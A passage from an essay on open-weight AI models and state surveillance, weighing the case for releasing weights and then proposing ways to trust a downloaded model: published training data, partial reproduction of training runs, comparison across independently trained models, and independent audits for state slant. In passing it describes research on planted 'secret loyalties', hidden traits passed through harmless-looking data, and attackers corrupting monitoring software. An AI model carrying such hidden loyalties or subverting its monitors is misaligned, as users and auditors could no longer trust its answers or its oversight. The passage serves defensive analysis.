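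Defenders of open weights reply that powerful states don't depend on open releases to get AI. China can order its companies to cooperate, and the United States can pay for models or try to compel a company to supply them. Even poor, isolated states can get AI. The HRF newsletter describes a South Korean report that North Korea has probably built working facial recognition and voice analysis, mostly on hardware from 2016 to 2018. A government without the skills can buy them, as Cambodia did when Chinese partners helped it connect 487 police cameras to a new command centre. On this view, keeping weights secret would deprive citizens of AI, while almost every police force could still get it.

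The reply is convincing about the abilities of powerful states. A strong model that anyone can download adds little to China's abilities and a great deal to those of a Chinese citizen. The reply is less convincing about smaller users, such as a provincial police force or a poor dictatorship, which may gain as much from a free model as their critics do. North Korean engineers can also use published research and software, so their progress doesn't show how they would have done without them. A release also removes the provider's power to refuse, even where it adds no new ability. That power matters in countries where companies can safely say no to officials, but it never mattered much in China.

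### What would make a downloaded model trustworthy

Published training data would help most with secret loyalties, since checking the data exposed the one that Lamerton and Roger planted. It would also let people see how much state media a model had learned from. Checking the data wouldn't catch everything, because experiments have passed hidden traits to a model through data that looks harmless.

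Outsiders also need a way to confirm that the published data are what the maker used. For ordinary software, they can rebuild a program from its public code and check that it matches the download, as the encrypted AI service Maple now allows for its app. Repeating a whole frontier training run would be too expensive for almost everyone. But if the maker publishes its training code and saves copies of the model at intervals, an auditor could repeat one short stretch and compare the results. Small numerical differences between machines would make this comparison less exact than it is for an app.

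People who can't inspect a model can still compare its answers with those of other companies' models. This helps only if the models don't share biases, and they often do. Models that learned from R1 picked up its censorship, and NVIDIA's model uses Beijing's terms in Simplified characters. Comparing three models that learned from the same web pages, or from one another, offers much less protection than comparing three that were trained independently.

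Audits need to come from independent groups for a similar reason. A Taiwanese legislator tested models for Beijing's views on Taiwan, an Estonian institute for Moscow's propaganda, and an American agency for the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. All three found something, but a government has little reason to look for its own slant, so universities and civil groups in several countries would have to do that. They would need money and detection tools that don't come from the company being audited. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that an attacker could corrupt the monitoring software too.

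Models that meet the first two conditions already exist. The non-profit Ai2 publishes the data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models, but Blaze Media's essay puts them near the bottom of the rankings for ability. For now, a campaigner has to choose between a strong model that nobody outside its maker can fully check and a weaker one open to anyone's inspection. She could use the strong one for tasks whose answers she can verify, such as finding a payment in a set of accounts, and keep OLMo for questions where she would have to rely on the model's answer.
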